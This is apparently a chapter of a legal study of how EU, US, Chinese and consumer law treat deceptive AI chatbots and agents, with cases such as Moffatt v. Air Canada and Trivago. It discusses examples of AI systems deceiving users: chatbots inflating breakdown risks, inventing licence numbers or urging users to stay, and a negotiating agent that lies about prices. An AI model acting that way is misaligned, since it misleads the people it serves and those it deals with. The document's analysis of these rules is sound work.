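A shop whose chatbot exaggerates how often washing machines break down can violate several laws besides the Article 5 ban, and most of them apply even without significant harm. Some laws require companies to disclose a particular fact, usually that the customer is dealing with an AI system. Others forbid companies to mislead customers about anything that matters to their decision. Most of the disclosure rules are recent and written for AI, while the rules against misleading people are older and apply to any seller.

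### The EU's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides the duty to disclose between an AI system's provider and its deployer.

| Duty | Who has it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
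| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's 2026 amendment gave existing providers four more months to meet the marking requirement. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, but the duties bind them whether or not they sign it.

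A provider doesn't have to identify a chatbot as AI if this is already obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that the chatbot is AI. The exception covers a coding tool for professional developers but not a help-desk chatbot, so Anna's provider would have to tell users that Anna is software. Calling Anna an "assistant" or adding a sentence to the terms and conditions would not be enough.

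The Commission usually accepts one clear notice at the start, but it expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to become attached, as with financial advice, companion apps and elderly users. A system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is. In the EU, these rules would cover a chatbot like the one that told Thongbue Wongbandue it was real.

An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. A hair salon would then know that a program is calling on a customer's behalf, but not whether the program is lying about the customer's budget.

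When deciding whether content is a deepfake, the European Commission considers whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful, regardless of whether anyone meant to deceive. Deepfakes include realistic depictions of people who don't exist and advertising images that make a product look better than it is. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is 15 million euros or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower.

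Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to label anything. Machine-readable marks partly solve this, because the provider adds them whatever the user intends. But a parent who hears a clone of their daughter's voice can't hear the mark, so it helps only if software checks the call. A label also shows only how content was made, so a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still leave out a 500-euro loan fee.

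### Disclosure rules in the United States

California's first bot law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law. Because the law requires an intention to mislead, it does not easily cover a chatbot that has learned to pass as human without anyone at the company intending it.

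A newer law, in force since January 2026, drops that requirement for companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires operators to give a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. People injured by a breach can sue and recover legal fees, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

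This law doesn't cover Anna. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists among its exclusions chatbots used only for customer service and video game characters that talk only about the game. The law also doesn't stop a companion chatbot that has identified itself as AI from saying that it misses the user.

A separate California law, AB 489, which Epstein Becker Green also describe, forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from stating or implying that a licensed health professional provides its output. The Instagram chatbots that gave Samantha Cole invented licence numbers did this. The law suits such cases better than a general AI notice, which doesn't correct a false belief about qualifications.

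Colorado, Utah and Maine have disclosure requirements similar to California's, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them, including the internet regulator and the ministry of public security, according to Latham & Watkins. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the Measures limit how models behave and make providers liable if they don't comply.

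Article 19 requires providers to offer users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. This addresses companion apps that discourage users from leaving more directly than anything in Article 50 or California's law. A regulator can check whether the exit works without deciding whether a chatbot's "I want to say one more thing" is true, deceptive or just tempting. But a convenient exit may do little for someone who stays because the chatbot's last message made them curious.

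The December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator would also have required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Separate Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a policy statement of 1983, and the test has three parts:

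- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The misleading point is material, which means it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

A chatbot that tells a customer the risk of a breakdown is 30% when it is 5% meets all three. It makes a false statement, a reasonable customer has no way to know it is false, and the risk is the main reason to buy a warranty.

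The FTC doesn't have to prove that the shop intended to mislead anyone, because the test concerns the effect on consumers. It doesn't have to prove significant harm either. If a claim is likely to affect people's choices, some of them would probably have chosen differently without it, and the FTC counts that as sufficient injury. The false "two rooms left" notice, which costs a traveller 18 euros and probably falls outside the Article 5 ban, would therefore meet the American test.

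Materiality also differs from decision loss, because the FTC needs to show only that a claim is likely to affect choices, not that it changed any particular one. A chatbot that falsely gave the breakdown risk as 15% would cause no loss to a customer who calculates by expected value, because the warranty is worth buying only if the risk is above 20%. But customers differ in how much they fear a large bill, and the false figure would persuade some of them to buy the warranty.

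The FTC's test covers some true statements and omissions. If reasonable consumers could read an advertisement in two ways and one is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. A seller who says a pill "halves the risk" could be liable if reasonable patients wrongly take this to mean that the pill makes a large difference to them. An assistant that quotes a loan's interest rate without its fee tells a half-truth, which can also be deceptive. However, the FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive, even when more information would have helped.

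Unfairness, the other half of section 5, does require substantial injury, but the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The European Commission's position on whether small losses add up under Article 5 is much less clear.

The FTC's main weakness is its limited remedies. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of winning refunds in court. It can seek fines more easily under specific rules, such as its 2024 rules against fake reviews and against impersonating businesses or government bodies. Consumers can't sue under section 5, though many state laws let them bring similar claims.

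### European consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from misleading consumers. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive explicitly covers cases where the information is factually correct, which makes it the clearest rule against reframing.

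It also bans misleading omissions. A trader breaks the rule by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, or by giving it in an unclear, ambiguous or untimely way. A trader could therefore be liable if its assistant omits the 500-euro fee, mentions it in the ninth paragraph or says "some charges may apply". Hiding the commercial purpose of a message can also count as a misleading omission.

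The directive bans some practices outright, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they affected anyone. These include bait and switch, fake consumer reviews, undisclosed paid rankings in search results, and false deadlines such as a fake countdown clock.

National authorities can order a trader to stop without proving intention, negligence or actual loss. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a Hungarian cable company that had mistakenly given a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that even one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading practice, whether or not it was intentional. A shop could therefore be liable if its chatbot got a breakdown figure wrong once, although that error is not deception as defined for the five categories and would probably not breach Article 5.

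The directive also gives users of companion apps some protection. The European Commission says that if a service depends on AI, this may be an essential characteristic that the trader must disclose before the customer signs up, even where the AI is so obvious that Article 50 requires no notice. In earlier guidance from 2021, the Commission also treated a decision to continue using a service as one the directive protects. That could cover a user who stays in a conversation because of a misleading message, even if they buy nothing.

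The Digital Services Act also bans designs that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies only to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so it does not cover a shop that sells its own goods through its own chatbot. It also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, which makes it narrower than its wording suggests.

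### Four cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The chatbot had most likely made an error that served no aim, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a chatbot that deceived customers because doing so sold more tickets.

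An Australian case comes closer to the loan example. The hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it helped people find the best price. In 2020, the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago's ranking algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid the company. In 66.8% of listings, the most prominent offer was more expensive than another one available. The site also displayed some offers beside a higher, crossed-out price that was for a better room at the same hotel. This was both obfuscating and reframing, since the site used real prices to make a false comparison. In 2022, the court imposed a penalty of 44.7 million Australian dollars.

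The FTC tried to hold Rytr liable for supplying the means of deception, but later reversed itself. Rytr sold an AI writing service with a tool for generating reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool added specific details that users had not supplied, and that some customers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. The technique was tricking, but Rytr had not posted the reviews itself. It accepted an order that barred it from selling such a service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside and concluded that its complaint had not met the requirements of the law.

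DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", also settled with the FTC. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. This is a case of imitating because the company falsely claimed a professional role for its chatbot. Under the final order of February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not claim that its chatbot works as well as a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

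A tribunal decided the Air Canada case, and a court decided the Trivago case. The two FTC cases ended in settlements, so no judge decided whether the allegations were true. The same applies to the lawsuit that the mother of one of the two teenagers brought against Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed in May 2025, including a claim of deceptive trade practices, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

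### Who is liable

A person who uses an AI system to commit fraud is liable under ordinary criminal law, but the authorities have to find them first, and the prosecution may still fail. The US telecoms regulator fined the consultant behind a call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

The company that deploys a chatbot is the easiest to hold responsible. It is easy to find, it profits from the sale, and courts can treat the chatbot's words as the company's own, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. Companies therefore have good reason to test a chatbot before using it and to demand guarantees from its supplier.

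Developers are harder to hold liable. Article 50 and AB 489 impose duties on them directly, but these duties cover only a few facts. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property and lost data, but not for money spent on a useless warranty. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

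A borrower who overpays because of a model's training would therefore normally claim against the comparison site, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. This is simple for the borrower, but it works badly if the site is small or bankrupt, or if a fault in one model misleads the customers of a thousand shops and each shop loses only a few cases.

### Which techniques the law covers well

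| Technique | Rules that fit it best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating | Article 50, US bot and companion laws, AB 489 | Fraudsters ignore disclosure rules, and few rules address displays of feeling |
| Obfuscating | EU rules on misleading omissions | An outsider can rarely tell why a system recommended something |
| Tricking | The EU's list of banned practices, the FTC's rule on fake reviews | People rarely complain about small losses or notice them |
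| Calculating | EU and US rules that don't require intention | The company holds most of the evidence |
| Reframing | The EU's rule on correct but misleading information, the FTC's test | Regulators need evidence of what people understood |

True but misleading frames are illegal more often than people might expect, at least in sales, but it is hard to prove that they mislead. To act against "halves the risk", a regulator may need a survey showing how patients interpret it. An AI system can word the claim differently for each patient, so the regulator would learn little about the other versions from a survey about one. The law is also weaker outside commerce. Neither section 5 nor the 2005 directive covers a chatbot that arranges true statements to mislead voters on behalf of a political party.

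The law is least settled for agents that bargain for someone else, such as the one that lied about the lowest price it would accept for a used bicycle. If that agent worked for a shop, consumer law would apply, and inventing a rival offer would probably be illegal. It is less clear whether lying about its lowest price would be, because buyers expect sellers to overstate what they need. American professional rules for lawyers recognise this convention and don't ordinarily treat a statement about what a client would settle for as a statement of material fact.

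Consumer law covers traders, so it doesn't apply if the agent works for a private seller. The buyer has to rely on the law of contract and fraud, where intention often matters. A seller who never told the agent to lie, and didn't know it had learned to, could deny intending to deceive.

The buyer may also use an AI agent. According to the European Commission, the duty to disclose doesn't cover exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. Consumer law is also hard to apply, because its tests depend on how an average consumer would understand a claim, and in these exchanges no consumer reads it. Courts could sensibly treat the buyer as misled when their agent relies on a false statement, as the law already does when a human representative is deceived. But they have yet to settle this for AI agents.

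### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is that it already forbids most of the deception that matters. It covers a false claim about a product's breakdown rate whether the claim comes from a person, a leaflet or a chatbot, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI, and the law doesn't become outdated when the technology changes. New disclosure rules mainly constrain companies that intend to comply, and they can do harm if they lead people to distrust bots that give accurate information.

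The strongest counterargument is that a general ban does little if nobody can detect breaches. The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark* summarises a paper on the draft AI Act by the legal scholar Mark Leiser. He argued that regulators can easily identify older dark patterns, such as hidden charges and preselected options. Algorithms that learn a person's biases and gradually change what that person sees are much harder to identify, he argued, and may escape the Digital Services Act and consumer law. He wanted explicit rules against influence that is gradual and not obvious.

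Leiser is right about detection, but a broader ban would not solve that problem by itself. Suppose a booking site earns 2 million euros from false shortage notices and has a 10% chance of being caught. The notices pay, on average, unless the penalty exceeds

2 million / 0.1 = 20 million euros.

If the chance of being caught rises to 40%, a penalty of 5 million is enough. Banning the notices a second time changes neither figure. Requiring the site to keep its sales test results and show them to regulators would raise the chance of being caught, because the results record which messages the site tried and why it kept the ones it did.

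In the EU, national law sets most fines for misleading consumers, although the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in coordinated cross-border cases. A traveller who lost 18 euros won't go to court alone, but EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue for a whole group.

New rules are most useful where existing law has nothing to apply to, as when AI agents negotiate with each other, or where a simple duty is easier to enforce than a general standard. For example, an inspector can check in a few minutes whether a chatbot identifies itself as one, lets users leave, or claims a licence it doesn't have. The Rytr case adds a reason to write such duties into statutes. The FTC's leadership changed within a year, and so did its view of the same conduct, although section 5 stayed the same.
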